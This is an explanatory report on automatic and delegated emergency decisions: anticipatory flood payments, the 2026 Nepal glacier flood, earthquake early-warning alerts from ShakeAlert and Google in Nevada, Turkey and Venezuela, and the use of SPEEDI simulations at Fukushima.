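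The 2025 release covered four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region, and WFP had no reserve money or food for flood emergencies if conditions got worse. Anticipatory action is still small in most places. The 146 releases worldwide in 2025 reached 9.6 million people, an average of about 66,000 per release, at roughly $12 a person. Being "reached" may also mean receiving modest help. Before a cyclone in Madagascar in February 2026, the Red Cross reached 80,000 to 100,000 people with warnings and help to evacuate, according to allAfrica.

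### The cost of paying for a flood that doesn't come

*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 pilot in Bangladesh in which the World Food Programme (WFP) took a low-cost first step on an uncertain forecast and waited for a better one before committing to a larger expense. The pilot used two triggers, both tied to the Bahadurabad gauge on the Jamuna River. The first required a forecast, ten days ahead, with more than a 50% chance that the flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days running, which happens about once in five years. When forecasts met this condition on 4 July, WFP started phoning households to check their details. The second trigger, which committed WFP to paying, was a water level of 20.35 metres in the five-day forecast, 0.85 metres above the official danger level. It was met on 11 July.

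WFP sent 4,500 taka to each of 23,434 households. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* gives the value of each payment as $53, so the total was about $1.24 million. If the flood hadn't come, the money would still have helped, because the households were very poor and spent most of it on food. The loss from a false alarm is how much more good the money would have done if WFP had saved it for a real flood.

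Suppose, with invented values, that a dollar of aid does 1 unit of good if paid after a flood, 1.5 if paid before one, and 0.7 if paid when no flood comes. Suppose also that any money saved goes to relief after a later flood. Paying early then gains 0.5 units per dollar if the flood comes and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. Over the whole round, the loss from a false alarm is equivalent to about $370,000 of post-flood relief. If p is the probability of a flood, paying early is better when 0.5p > 0.3(1 − p), so the threshold for acting is a probability of 37.5%.

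If the money instead bought something useless without a flood, such as temporary flood barriers, a false alarm would lose the full 1 unit per dollar, and the threshold would rise to about 67%. An agency can therefore send cash on a much less certain forecast than it would need to buy barriers.

### What the money did in Bangladesh

The flood came and was one of the longest in decades. Pople and colleagues surveyed 9,038 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. WFP had no time to choose recipients at random, but it paid only through the mobile-money company bKash, so households on the same aid lists got nothing if they lacked a working bKash account. This allowed the researchers to compare 6,803 households selected for payment with 2,235 that had missed out, mostly within the same villages.

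| Outcome | Households not selected | Estimated effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action before the flood | 53% | +6 percentage points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Evacuated household members | 30% | +3 points |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

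The largest effect was on going without food, but it comes from a smaller survey five months after the payments, in which people had to recall in December what had happened in July. Selected households also lost slightly fewer animals and belongings. Their adults weren't eating measurably better after three months. They were after five months, but by then the gaps in children's meals and life satisfaction had closed. These effects are fairly small, but the payment was worth about two weeks of food.

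The comparison is good for a study done in an emergency, though weaker than a randomised trial. The researchers had no data on the households from before the flood, so they couldn't compare earlier incomes or assets. Selected households had slightly more schooling, but the effects on children's meals and life satisfaction were similar among people with no schooling. Neighbours may have felt worse after seeing others get money, which would exaggerate the effect on life satisfaction. But 12% of the comparison group said they had received a WFP payment, which would make the effects look smaller than they were.

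The study also can't show that early cash works better than late cash, because no group received the same sum soon after the flood. The 2020 payments were clearly faster than WFP's payments after the 2019 flood, which reached people about 100 days after the peak. But it is unknown whether they did more good than a payment a week after the peak would have done. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), reported less costly borrowing and a small benefit from each extra day of notice. In the 2026 version, the borrowing effect is no longer statistically significant, and the benefit of an extra day disappears once the researchers correct for testing many outcomes.

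Evidence from elsewhere is still limited. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods* summarises a separate study of early action in Bangladesh in 2020, which found several benefits and some unexpected results. Pople and colleagues say a 2025 study of payments to Mongolian herders before a severe winter complements their own. They also warn that Bangladesh is an unusually favourable case because its river forecasts are very accurate.

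### The flood from the Nepal–China border

The Bangladeshi trigger was designed for monsoon floods on a large river, which forecasters can predict days ahead. On 26 August 2026, a flood with a different cause came down the Bhote Kosi river from China into Nepal.

A mass of rock and ice collapsed from the Lirung massif at 08:37 Nepal time, according to *RHA Report No. NP3*, a rapid assessment of the disaster by Liu, Khatri and colleagues (2026). The debris dammed a tributary, but the dam gave way, probably within a few minutes. The flood hit the border post at Rasuwagadhi at 08:44. By 28 August the authorities had confirmed 469 deaths, and more than 1,000 people were still missing.

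Nepal's river gauges report every ten minutes, and the country's flood warning levels are based on water height. In Nepali Times' *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early warning system*, the water policy specialist Devesh Belbase reports that the border gauge showed 1.62 metres and falling at 08:40, and that the flood destroyed it before the next reading. Two more gauges downstream stopped reporting at 3.8 and 3.55 metres, both below their warning levels. The river did not cross a warning level at any gauge until 11:20, about 100 km downstream.

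Forecasters in Nepal learned of the flood at 09:00, when a district office phoned them. By 09:15 they had sent the first alerts, and nearly 680,000 text messages went out within a minute. Most of the delay came before anyone at the forecasting office knew of the flood, whereas in Valencia in 2024 an alert waited for authorisation. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026) reports that some people survived by luck, without a warning.

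The messages came too late for people at the border but helped people downstream. The flood reached Betrawati, 36 km from the border, at around 09:25, according to OnlineKhabar's *Rasuwa flood raises questions over Nepal's early warning system*. A school principal in Bidur moved 1,643 pupils to higher ground before the flood arrived.

The last gauge, at Devghat, stayed below its warning level all day. The flow there peaked at a rate the river reaches every two or three years, so a payment trigger set at that gauge for a one-in-five-year flow, the threshold used in Bangladesh, would have released no money. Google's model, as Nearing and colleagues describe it, would not have helped either, because it works from weather and maps, neither of which would have shown that a mountainside was about to fall.

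Belbase proposes a second trigger based on how fast the water rises. It would have raised an alarm at Devghat, where the river rose almost 2 metres in two hours, but not at the border, where the gauge never recorded a rise. An alarm for missing readings might have done slightly better, but gauges also stop reporting because of flat batteries and bad phone signals. Waiting for a second gauge to fail would have reduced these false alarms, but the flood was moving so fast that the next gauge probably failed at about 09:00, just as the phone call came in.

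An earlier warning would have needed seismic instruments, which Liu and colleagues note could pick up the collapse's signal, above magnitude 4, before the water reached any gauge. The glacier also showed signs beforehand, with the ice moving quickly and the meltwater turning brown by 24 August. But no warning system for glacier collapses was operating there, and Nepal has no arrangement for getting flood data from the Chinese side, according to Nepali Times' *The danger of living downstream from the Tibetan Plateau* (2026). The glaciologist Miriam Jackson says in Chaitanya's *Nepal floods disaster exposes blind spot in Himalayan glacier risk assessment* (2026) that such collapses are far harder to predict than floods from glacial lakes. A glacial lake flood had killed at least 18 people on the same river in July 2025.

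Nepal also had not agreed in advance what action a warning should trigger. At 08:00 that morning, the daily flood bulletin had listed Rasuwa, the border district, at high risk of flash floods. It listed 30 districts at some level of risk, which is normal in the monsoon, and schools and bus companies had no rules for how to respond. Belbase wants a national protocol that attaches fixed duties to each warning level.

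### Why payments are easier to delegate than evacuations

A payment sent in error gives a poor household some extra money, and the total loss cannot exceed the size of the fund. A mistaken evacuation order makes people leave their homes, work and animals, can endanger the old and the sick, and may lead people to ignore the next order. These harms are harder to limit in advance and cannot be fully compensated.

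Mistaken payments can still do harm. In Nigeria, where WFP had no reserve, money spent on a false alarm would not have been available for a real flood. People may also treat a payment as a warning. In Bangladesh, selected households were slightly more likely to say they had received an early warning, and more of them evacuated, so a mistaken payment might also lead a few families to evacuate unnecessarily.

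Failing to act is also less dangerous with payments than with evacuation orders. An evacuation order is of very little use once the water has arrived. If a trigger misses a flood, an aid agency can still pay afterwards, as WFP did in 2019, although people will have gone hungry in the meantime.

There is usually more time to check a payment than an evacuation order, too. In Bangladesh, WFP had three days between the second trigger and the first transfers, long enough for someone to notice a faulty forecast. Along the upper Bhote Kosi, a person checking an evacuation order would have had a few minutes at most, so the case for letting a machine send it is stronger, even though a mistake would do more harm.

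## Earthquake alerts sent without a human decision

A person checking an evacuation order on the upper Bhote Kosi would have had a few minutes. In an earthquake, most people in danger have less than one minute between the start of the quake and the worst shaking, so warning systems send alerts automatically. In 2025 one of these systems, ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, warned of an earthquake that didn't happen. In 2023 another, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, mistook a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey for a small one.

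Both systems compare measured waves with those an earthquake at a given place would produce, using methods engineers tuned on past events. As their operators describe them, neither is AI in the strict sense.

### From the first waves to the alert

Nobody can predict earthquakes, so early warning starts only once a fault has begun to slip. The slip sends out two main kinds of wave: P-waves, which do little damage, and S-waves, which do most of it. P-waves travel at about 6 km per second and S-waves at 3 to 4 km per second, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google Warned Android Users Seconds Before Venezuela's Earthquakes Struck* (2026). A data signal is far faster than both, so if sensors near the source pick up the P-waves, a computer can warn people further away before the S-waves reach them.

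The computer first checks whether several sensors picked up shaking at times that fit a single source, and this check also gives the earthquake's location. It then estimates the magnitude, the size of the earthquake at its source, from the strength of the first waves. It uses the location and magnitude to predict the intensity, which is how strongly the ground will shake at each place. On the scale that American seismologists use, intensity III is weak shaking, IV is light and V is moderate. Phones get an alert if the predicted intensity at their location reaches a preset threshold.

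Magnitude is the hardest part to estimate. A large earthquake starts on a small patch of fault and may keep growing for a minute or more, so its first few seconds can look much like those of a smaller one. Waiting gives a better estimate but leaves less time for warning. Even a small error in magnitude matters, because an increase of one means about 32 times as much energy.

### Why nobody can approve the alert

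The warning time at a given place is the time the S-waves take to get there minus the time the alert takes to arrive. S-waves travelling at 3.5 km per second reach a town 100 km away in about 29 seconds. If people there receive an alert 10 seconds after the earthquake starts, they have about 19 seconds to take cover. If someone spends 30 seconds checking the alert before sending it, it arrives after 40 seconds, about 11 seconds after the S-waves.

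| Distance from the source | S-waves arrive after | Warning from an automatic alert at 10 s | Warning after a 30-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km | 10 s | None | None |
| 100 km | 29 s | 19 s | None |
| 150 km | 43 s | 33 s | 3 s |
| 300 km | 86 s | 76 s | 46 s |

An automatic alert arrives too late for people within 35 km of the earthquake. Having a person check the alert before it is sent would extend that radius to 140 km and make the area without any warning 16 times as large. In most earthquakes, nearly everyone who could get hurt is within that larger area. There also isn't time for a person to veto an automatic alert.

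At 300 km from the earthquake, there is time to check an alert before sending it, but human review probably isn't the best use of that time. The system could instead wait another 20 seconds to collect data from more sensors before alerting distant phones. People 300 km away would still have almost a minute of warning.

### The Nevada earthquake that didn't happen

Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada. Its automatic summary predicted moderate shaking in Carson City after about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno after about 12 (ShakeAlert, 2025). Alerts went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, California's MyShake app and phone operating systems. Some reached the San Francisco Bay Area, about 320 km away (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*).

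Five seismometers near the border between California and Nevada sent false readings, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three came from faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres, and a fourth came from a broken seismometer. The fifth came from local noise at an urban station, where noise is common but rarely strong enough to cause concern. The processing software interpreted the five readings as one earthquake.

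Requiring several stations to agree protects much less when their errors share a cause, as they did at three of these five stations. If any one fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given period (an invented figure), five independent faults would coincide with a probability of 1 in 10^15. If one fault affected three stations, only three faults would need to coincide, and the probability would be 1 in 10^9, a million times higher. SFist reported that Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, suggested the trouble began with a faulty power system at one station.

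The software had safeguards against signals like these, but USGS says they "proved insufficient". It hasn't said which ones failed, or whether the software took account of working stations nearby that recorded nothing. ShakeAlert's summary lists no reporting stations within 100 km of the epicentre, but that may be because there was no confirmed epicentre to measure from. USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers. It described its January analysis as preliminary and doesn't appear to have published a final report.

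A person on duty would probably have approved the false alert. Its location was plausible. A real magnitude 5.7 earthquake had struck 63 km east of Carson City in December 2024 (ShakeAlert, 2024), and ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026) reports another in Lyon County in April 2026, four months after the false alert. To reject the alert, the person would have needed to work out within a few seconds that five stations were wrong for three different reasons.

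ShakeAlert was also working at the edge of its network, since Nevada isn't one of the states it serves. In the 2024 earthquake, its first message took 16.3 seconds. S-waves would have reached Carson City about 2 seconds later, leaving hardly enough time to deliver the alert. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) describes a plan with USGS to extend ShakeAlert to the state. More stations there should make alerts faster and a few faulty readings easier to recognise.

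People who got the false alert could tell within about half a minute that no strong shaking had followed. USGS cancelled it several minutes later. By then, the cancellation mainly helped stop the confusion from spreading. Lyon County asked residents not to call the emergency number, according to 2 News Nevada (2025).

### A true alert that most people didn't need

On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California. It damaged houses, broke water pipes and cut power to about 10,000 customers, according to KTVU's *Freight train running through our house*. ShakeAlert placed it within half a kilometre of its true location and sent its first message after 5.5 seconds. ShakeAlert (2026) gives the first magnitude estimate as 5.7, close to the actual 5.6. The estimate rose to 6.1 at 16.9 seconds, then fell to 5.8.

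The temporary rise mattered because nobody can take back an alert once it reaches a phone, so the largest estimate determines how far the alerts go, even if a later one is better. People in Reno, about 290 km away, got an alert. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, Palma (2026) reports that Rowe blames an initial estimate that was too high, but ShakeAlert's figures suggest that the later peak of 6.1 contributed more.

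Willits was only 12 km from the epicentre, so S-waves would have arrived after about 4 seconds, before ShakeAlert had sent anything. Reno would have had more than a minute to prepare for shaking that was weak at most. The people who most need a warning are often too close to the epicentre to get one. A faster algorithm can shrink the area where alerts arrive too late, but can't eliminate it.

Robert de Groot of USGS first estimated that well over a million people were alerted. He later raised the figure to more than 4 million, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Most people in the Bay Area felt nothing, KRCB (2026) reported. They got alerts because MyShake uses a low threshold. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists that threshold as magnitude 4.5 and weak shaking, compared with magnitude 5.0 and light shaking for Wireless Emergency Alerts. In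 CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, de Groot says people as far away as San Jose and Modesto probably got their alerts from MyShake because of its lower threshold.

The cost-loss rule supports a low threshold for phone alerts because getting under a table takes only a few seconds and might prevent a serious injury. Rowe said she would rather get an alert and feel no shaking than miss one that mattered.

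A low threshold also helps in the largest earthquakes. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* describes simulations of one of ShakeAlert's algorithms, EPIC, on the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. EPIC uses only four seconds of P-wave data, so it tends to underestimate large earthquakes. But with thresholds of weak or light shaking, its alerts still reached a wide area quickly and gave up to 20–30 seconds of warning in places that went on to shake violently. If ShakeAlert alerted only the places where it already expected strong shaking, some of these people would be alerted too late. Warning them in time means accepting some unnecessary alerts in moderate earthquakes.

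The harm from alerts sent to people who feel no shaking depends on whether they stop paying attention. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that 79% of survey respondents who got one of Google's alerts but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. That is encouraging, but people who had grown tired of the alerts may have been less likely to answer or may have turned them off.

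### Machines that act on the warning

A person who receives a phone alert still decides whether to take cover, but some systems respond to an earthquake without any human decision. In the 1990s Japan Railways developed UrEDAS to brake its high-speed Shinkansen trains automatically when it detected an earthquake nearby, according to the encyclopaedia article *Earthquake early warning system*. The Japan Meteorological Agency based its nationwide public warning system, which became fully operational in 2007, partly on UrEDAS.

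Even a short delay in braking can leave a train moving much faster when the S-waves arrive. Suppose a train is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and can safely slow by 1 metre per second every second. With 19 seconds of warning, it can slow to about 40 km/h before the waves arrive. If a controller takes 10 of those seconds to approve the braking, the train is still travelling at about 76 km/h and has more than three times as much energy to lose in a derailment.

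Stopping a train by mistake delays passengers, but staff can restart it once they know the alert was false. Shutting off a city's gas supply is harder to undo because engineers may have to check buildings before they turn it back on. Each operator should therefore set its own threshold, even if they all use the same earthquake data. A railway might brake its trains on a fairly uncertain warning, while a gas company might reasonably wait for stronger evidence.

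### Google's alerts in Turkey

Google's system detects earthquakes with the accelerometers in Android phones, the sensors that turn the screen when someone rotates the phone. It needs no seismometers, which many countries at risk can't afford. When a phone lying still detects something like a P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's server, which looks for many phones shaking in a pattern that fits an earthquake. In the three US states that ShakeAlert serves, Google relays ShakeAlert's warnings instead.

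By the end of 2023 the system covered 98 countries. Stogaitis says the number of people worldwide with access to earthquake warnings rose from about 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, largely because of the system.

The system sends a "Be Aware" alert where it expects light shaking and "Take Action" where it expects stronger shaking. Only the "Take Action" alert takes over the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. The difference was crucial in south-eastern Turkey on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck at 04:17, while most people were asleep. That earthquake and a second large one later that day killed more than 55,000 people, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*.

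Google's system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. That was about three units too low, which means the system underestimated the earthquake's energy by a factor of roughly 30,000. An earthquake of magnitude 4.9 shakes only a small area strongly, so the system sent 469 Take Action alerts. About half a million people got the quieter Be Aware alert. The system also underestimated the second earthquake and sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under 4 million Be Aware alerts.

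Google's researchers later revised the algorithm and tested it on a simulation of the first earthquake. The new version would have sent Take Action alerts to 10 million phones and Be Aware alerts to another 67 million. The BBC reports that people within 158 km of the epicentre could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. That matches the earlier calculation, since S-waves take about 45 seconds to travel 158 km and an alert might arrive after 10 seconds.

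The simulation shows how many people Google failed to alert properly, but not how many of them a proper alert would have saved. People near the epicentre would have had little or no warning, and even 35 seconds may not be enough for someone on an upper floor to get out of a collapsing building. The researchers also knew the right answer when they revised the algorithm, so a better test is how it performs in large earthquakes that it wasn't tuned on.

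Every early-warning system struggles to tune its algorithms for large earthquakes, as Google told the BBC, but that doesn't explain an error of three units of magnitude. The simulations of ShakeAlert's algorithm gave early estimates of around magnitude 7 for both Turkish earthquakes, but they used a dense network of seismometers. The Earthquake Network app (EQN), described in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, is a fairer comparison because it also relies on phones. EQN had only about 33,000 users in Turkey. It detected the magnitude 7.8 earthquake live after 12.1 seconds, using 20 phones, and gave some users up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking. Phones could therefore provide a useful warning that night, even with far fewer of them than Google had.

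### Two years to disclose a failure

In 2023 BBC reporters spent months looking for people in the earthquake zone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake, and found none. Google told them that the system had "performed well". In a statement quoted by Android Authority, it said that the system had detected both earthquakes and that many factors, including internet access and the time of night, affect whether users receive, notice or act on an alert. The statement may have been true, but it directed attention to users and their connections when the main problem was Google's estimate.

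Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave the details in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, published in the journal Science in July 2025. They cited "limitations to the detection algorithms" and presented the post-event analysis as a way to improve the system. Publishing a failure in a leading journal is much better than not publishing it, and diagnosing the cause may well have taken a long time. But Google presumably knew within days how many alerts it had sent. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was very frustrated that the information had taken more than two years to come out.

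Google's own blog post about the paper leaves out the failure. Stogaitis includes the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in the range of those detected, but his three examples of the system's performance are all successes. He also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. The median is little use for judging this kind of failure. The system sends alerts for about 60 earthquakes a month, most of them moderate, so one estimate that is off by three magnitude units hardly changes the median.

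In a user survey reported in the paper, 36% of respondents said the alert came before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it. Only the first group got a useful early warning.

### Venezuela in June 2026

Venezuela has no national earthquake warning system. On 24 June 2026, the same day as the Willits earthquake, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck the country, and one of magnitude 7.5 followed about 39 seconds later. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that phones detected the first P-waves within three seconds and that Google sent its first warnings six seconds later. According to Google, the alerts reached 11.4 million people and gave them between a few seconds and two minutes of warning. Nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were Take Action alerts.

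The system again had trouble estimating the magnitude, though much less than in Turkey. It treated the overlapping waves as one large event. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes screenshots of an alert giving a magnitude of 6.2. Alerts go out before an earthquake has finished growing, so a low early figure is normal, and a later estimate may have been higher. Even so, sending 1.4 million urgent alerts instead of 469 is good evidence that the revised algorithm handles large earthquakes better.

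In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report that the system took 5.31 seconds to detect a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025 and alerted more than 16 million users. Stogaitis's blog post had put the number of alerts at over 11 million. The paper gives a precision of 99%, which presumably means that almost everyone who got an alert was somewhere that shook. But this is largely the same team evaluating its own system, and the earthquake was much smaller than those of 2023.

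It is still unclear how many lives the alerts saved in Venezuela. More than 2,000 people died, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences says perhaps several hundred were saved. Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the alerts at Google and teaches at Harvard, describes the evidence in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026). The evidence is mainly a survey of people who got alerts, thousands of comments and hundreds of videos, some of which show the alert arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. The videos are convincing evidence that many people had time to act, but they can't be used to estimate how many lives were saved, because they come only from people who got an alert and survived.

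Google's total also can't show how many people in the worst-hit areas got only the quieter alert or no alert, which is the kind of figure that revealed the failure in Turkey.

### Who is responsible for an automatic alert

No one decides to send an earthquake alert at the moment it goes out, so people have to take responsibility for the decisions made before and after. For ShakeAlert, USGS is responsible for the estimate of the earthquake, and the partners that deliver the alerts are responsible for the thresholds they apply to it. A complaint about an unnecessary MyShake alert in San Jose is therefore mostly about a threshold chosen in California's name, while the false report of an earthquake in Nevada was USGS's error. Outside the three US states that ShakeAlert covers, Google both makes the estimate and sets the thresholds for its own alerts.

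Testing is the best way to find a fault before it matters. Engineers can replay recordings of past earthquakes, as Google did with Turkey, but only after the system has failed. Before 2023, probably few very large earthquakes had struck near many Android phones, so the engineers would have needed to simulate them. For ShakeAlert, a useful test would feed the software bad data from several stations at once, including stations that share a power supply or data link. Testing on the public has its own risks. In October 2023, a ShakeAlert drill planned for 10:19 a.m. set off phones around the Bay Area at 3:19 a.m. because of a time-zone mistake, according to SFist.

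Thresholds can also limit the damage when the software is wrong. In March 2026 USGS's automatic detection system reported several earthquakes in California that hadn't happened. Their supposed magnitudes were 3.2 to 3.8, below the minimum for a phone alert, and no alarms went off.

Retracting a false alert requires someone on duty with the authority to do it. A retraction comes too late to affect whether people take cover, but it can stop needless emergency calls and let operators restart trains. The need is the same when a person sends a false alert by mistake, as in Hawaii in 2018. That alert warned of a missile, and people couldn't tell within half a minute that it was false, as they could with an earthquake alert. Oman Observer reports that Google apologised for a false earthquake alert in Brazil in February 2025.

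The two operators differ most in what they publish. ShakeAlert produced its summary of the false Nevada alert about five minutes after sending the alert, and it keeps a public list of such summaries that runs to November 2026. Each summary gives the estimates and their timing, so outsiders can check claims such as the one about the first Willits estimate. USGS disclaims liability for how anyone uses the summaries, but liability for an automated decision itself is a separate legal question.

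USGS also has to answer to elected politicians. Six days after the false alert, five members of Congress wrote to its director (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked what had caused the false readings, what safeguards existed, how USGS was working with local emergency officials and what criteria trigger an alert. The public account in January covered the causes in some detail and the safeguards only in outline. It was incomplete, but it came less than six weeks after the alert, while Google's took more than two years.

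Google runs the alert system itself in the countries it covers, and their parliaments have much less power over a foreign company than Congress has over a federal agency. The company says its alerts supplement national systems and don't replace them, but Venezuela had no national system. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, told the BBC that Google needs to be very transparent about how well the alerts work, and asked whether some countries might decide not to build their own system because Google already has one.

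To make that choice sensibly, a government would need a report after every large earthquake showing how many phones at each level of shaking received each type of alert, and how many seconds before the S-waves arrived. Totals and user surveys aren't enough. Google eventually produced much of this information for Turkey. The BBC asked the company how the system had performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, but hadn't received a reply by the time its article came out.

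## Simulations at Fukushima in 2011 and in the Covid-19 pandemic

A radioactive plume drifts for hours or days and an epidemic grows over weeks, so officials have time to discuss a simulation before they act, unlike in an earthquake. But a simulation needs starting data. When reactors failed at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, nobody knew how much radioactive material was escaping. In early 2020, nobody knew how fast Covid-19 was spreading in Britain or what share of infected people it would kill. Japanese officials made almost no use of their simulation, and British ministers often mistook theirs for a prediction. Neither simulation was AI, because people had written the rules for both.

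### What SPEEDI could still compute

Japan's SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information) dates from the 1980s. It computes where the wind will carry radioactive material and how much radiation people in each place will receive. In its report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan explains that SPEEDI normally combines data on the release with weather forecasts and a map of the terrain. The accident cut off the release data, so SPEEDI couldn't forecast doses.

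It could still forecast directions, because the concentration at any place is proportional to the amount released. Let q(s) be the amount released in hour s, and a(x, s) the concentration that one unit released in that hour would cause at place x. Then:

concentration at x = sum over all hours s of a(x, s) × q(s)

SPEEDI could compute a from the weather and terrain, but q could come only from the plant. The operators therefore assumed a steady release of one unit an hour and mapped where it would go.

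A map like this can mislead if the real release comes in bursts. Suppose the wind blows towards village A in the first hour and village B in the second, and one unit released in either hour would cause the same concentration in the village downwind. The map shows both villages equally affected, but if everything escapes in the second hour, only village B is affected.

Radiation measurements on the ground can be used to estimate how much a plant released. If a release of one unit would cause a reading of 0.01 at a monitoring post and the post shows 50, the plant released about 5,000 units. Multiplying the whole map for a one-unit release by 5,000 then estimates radiation in places nobody has measured. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, used this method to produce the first SPEEDI map that the public saw, on 23 March. A US government modelling centre also estimated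 the release from field measurements, and produced more than 300 analyses and predictions by late May. That took over 5,000 hours of expert work, which no town hall could have done on the first night.

### Where the people of Namie went

Many officials could have viewed the one-unit maps, because SPEEDI had terminals at the science ministry, the nuclear safety agency, the Nuclear Safety Commission, the local emergency headquarters and Fukushima prefecture, according to the Japanese government's report. Operators began producing hourly maps on 11 March, the day of the earthquake and tsunami. A few maps reached staff at the prime minister's office that night, but not the prime minister. The prefecture received 86 emails with SPEEDI results over the next few days and deleted 65 of them. The science ministry passed results to US forces on 14 March, nine days before the public saw any.

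The government meanwhile ordered evacuations within a radius of 3 km of the plant at first and 20 km by the evening of 12 March, but the orders didn't specify which direction to go. Grist's *Japan's government allowed evacuations into radiation plume's path* (2011) reports that residents of Namie, a town just north of the plant, went north because they expected the winter wind to blow south. According to the press report *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*, the town moved its offices to Tsushima, a district in the north-west. Thousands of people spent three nights there.

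On 15 March the wind carried a large radioactive release north-west, and rain and snow washed it onto the ground. The town moved people again that day. That evening, a science ministry monitoring car in Namie measured 330 microsieverts an hour, according to ICANPS, the government's investigation committee. Anyone who stayed outdoors at that level for a day would have received about 8 millisieverts, roughly three times the average person's yearly dose from natural sources.

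ICANPS reports that the ministry realised it might have to explain the danger and say whether people should leave, but thought it might struggle to assess this alone. The government didn't order the evacuation of the rest of the contaminated area to the north-west until 22 April. By then it had plenty of measurements, so the missing release data can't explain the delay.

### Four inquiries and two answers

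Three of the main investigations concluded that officials should have used SPEEDI to plan the evacuation. ICANPS's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* lists the use of SPEEDI among the measures in which the authorities didn't sufficiently consider the victims' circumstances. The committee's interim report had found that SPEEDI's calculations could have prevented much of the confusion, and that the government had in effect just told residents to flee. Grist, summarising a New York Times investigation, says officials avoided the data because nobody wanted to take responsibility.

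Japan's parliament set up the first independent commission in its history, which published its findings as NAIIC (2012). Unlike the others, it concluded that SPEEDI's predictions were of limited use for deciding on evacuations. The map of 23 March, which looked accurate, relied on measurements taken after the release, so nobody could have produced it on 12 March. The one-unit maps that did exist changed from hour to hour with the wind.

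A map on 12 March might not have ruled out Tsushima either, because the release that affected it most came three days later. Someone would have had to keep checking new maps and warn the town as the wind turned.

The inquiries disagree less than they appear to, because officials faced two decisions. To decide whether to evacuate a town, they needed an estimate of the dose, and SPEEDI couldn't give one. Once they had ordered people out, someone had to choose a direction. Going north was about as hard as going south or west, so under the cost-loss rule a map was worth using if it was better than the guesses people in Namie were already making about the wind.

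### Measured radiation instead of a forecast

Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency in 2012 with a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. In October 2014 the regulator decided that evacuation decisions should no longer rely on SPEEDI's predictions. It argued that nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will release material or how much, and that acting on a wrong forecast could expose people to more radiation.

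Under the guidelines of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, people within about 5 km of a plant leave when the plant's condition reaches a defined level of danger, ideally before any release. People between about 5 and 30 km away first shelter indoors. Further action depends on whether measured radiation reaches preset levels. At 500 microsieverts an hour, the authorities identify the affected area and evacuate it within hours, and at 20 microsieverts an hour, people move out within about a week. In *Sheltering or Evacuation?*, Yamazawa, Kimura and colleagues discuss the monitoring that such rules require.

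The reading of 330 in Namie falls between the two thresholds, so it wouldn't have triggered an immediate evacuation under the new rules. But if the level had stayed above 20, people would have had to leave by about 23 March, a month before the actual order came.

One reason to base evacuations on measurements rather than simulations is that evacuation itself does harm. Dozens of patients from one hospital near the plant died during or soon after a chaotic evacuation. If officials followed a simulation that produced a new plume every hour, they could send frail people onto the roads unnecessarily or move a convoy into the path of the next release. Officials also have less room to argue with a measured value, and the science ministry's hesitation in March 2011 shows why they might need that constraint.

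One objection to relying on monitors instead of forecasts is that people nearby are already receiving a dose when a monitor shows a dangerous level. The disaster can also disable the monitors, as in Fukushima prefecture, where the earthquake and tsunami put 23 of 24 fixed monitoring posts out of action. Some prefectures with nuclear plants objected to losing the forecasts, and in 2016 the national government allowed local authorities to use predictions on their own responsibility. This compromise is awkward because local authorities have the fewest specialists but must make the hardest judgement.

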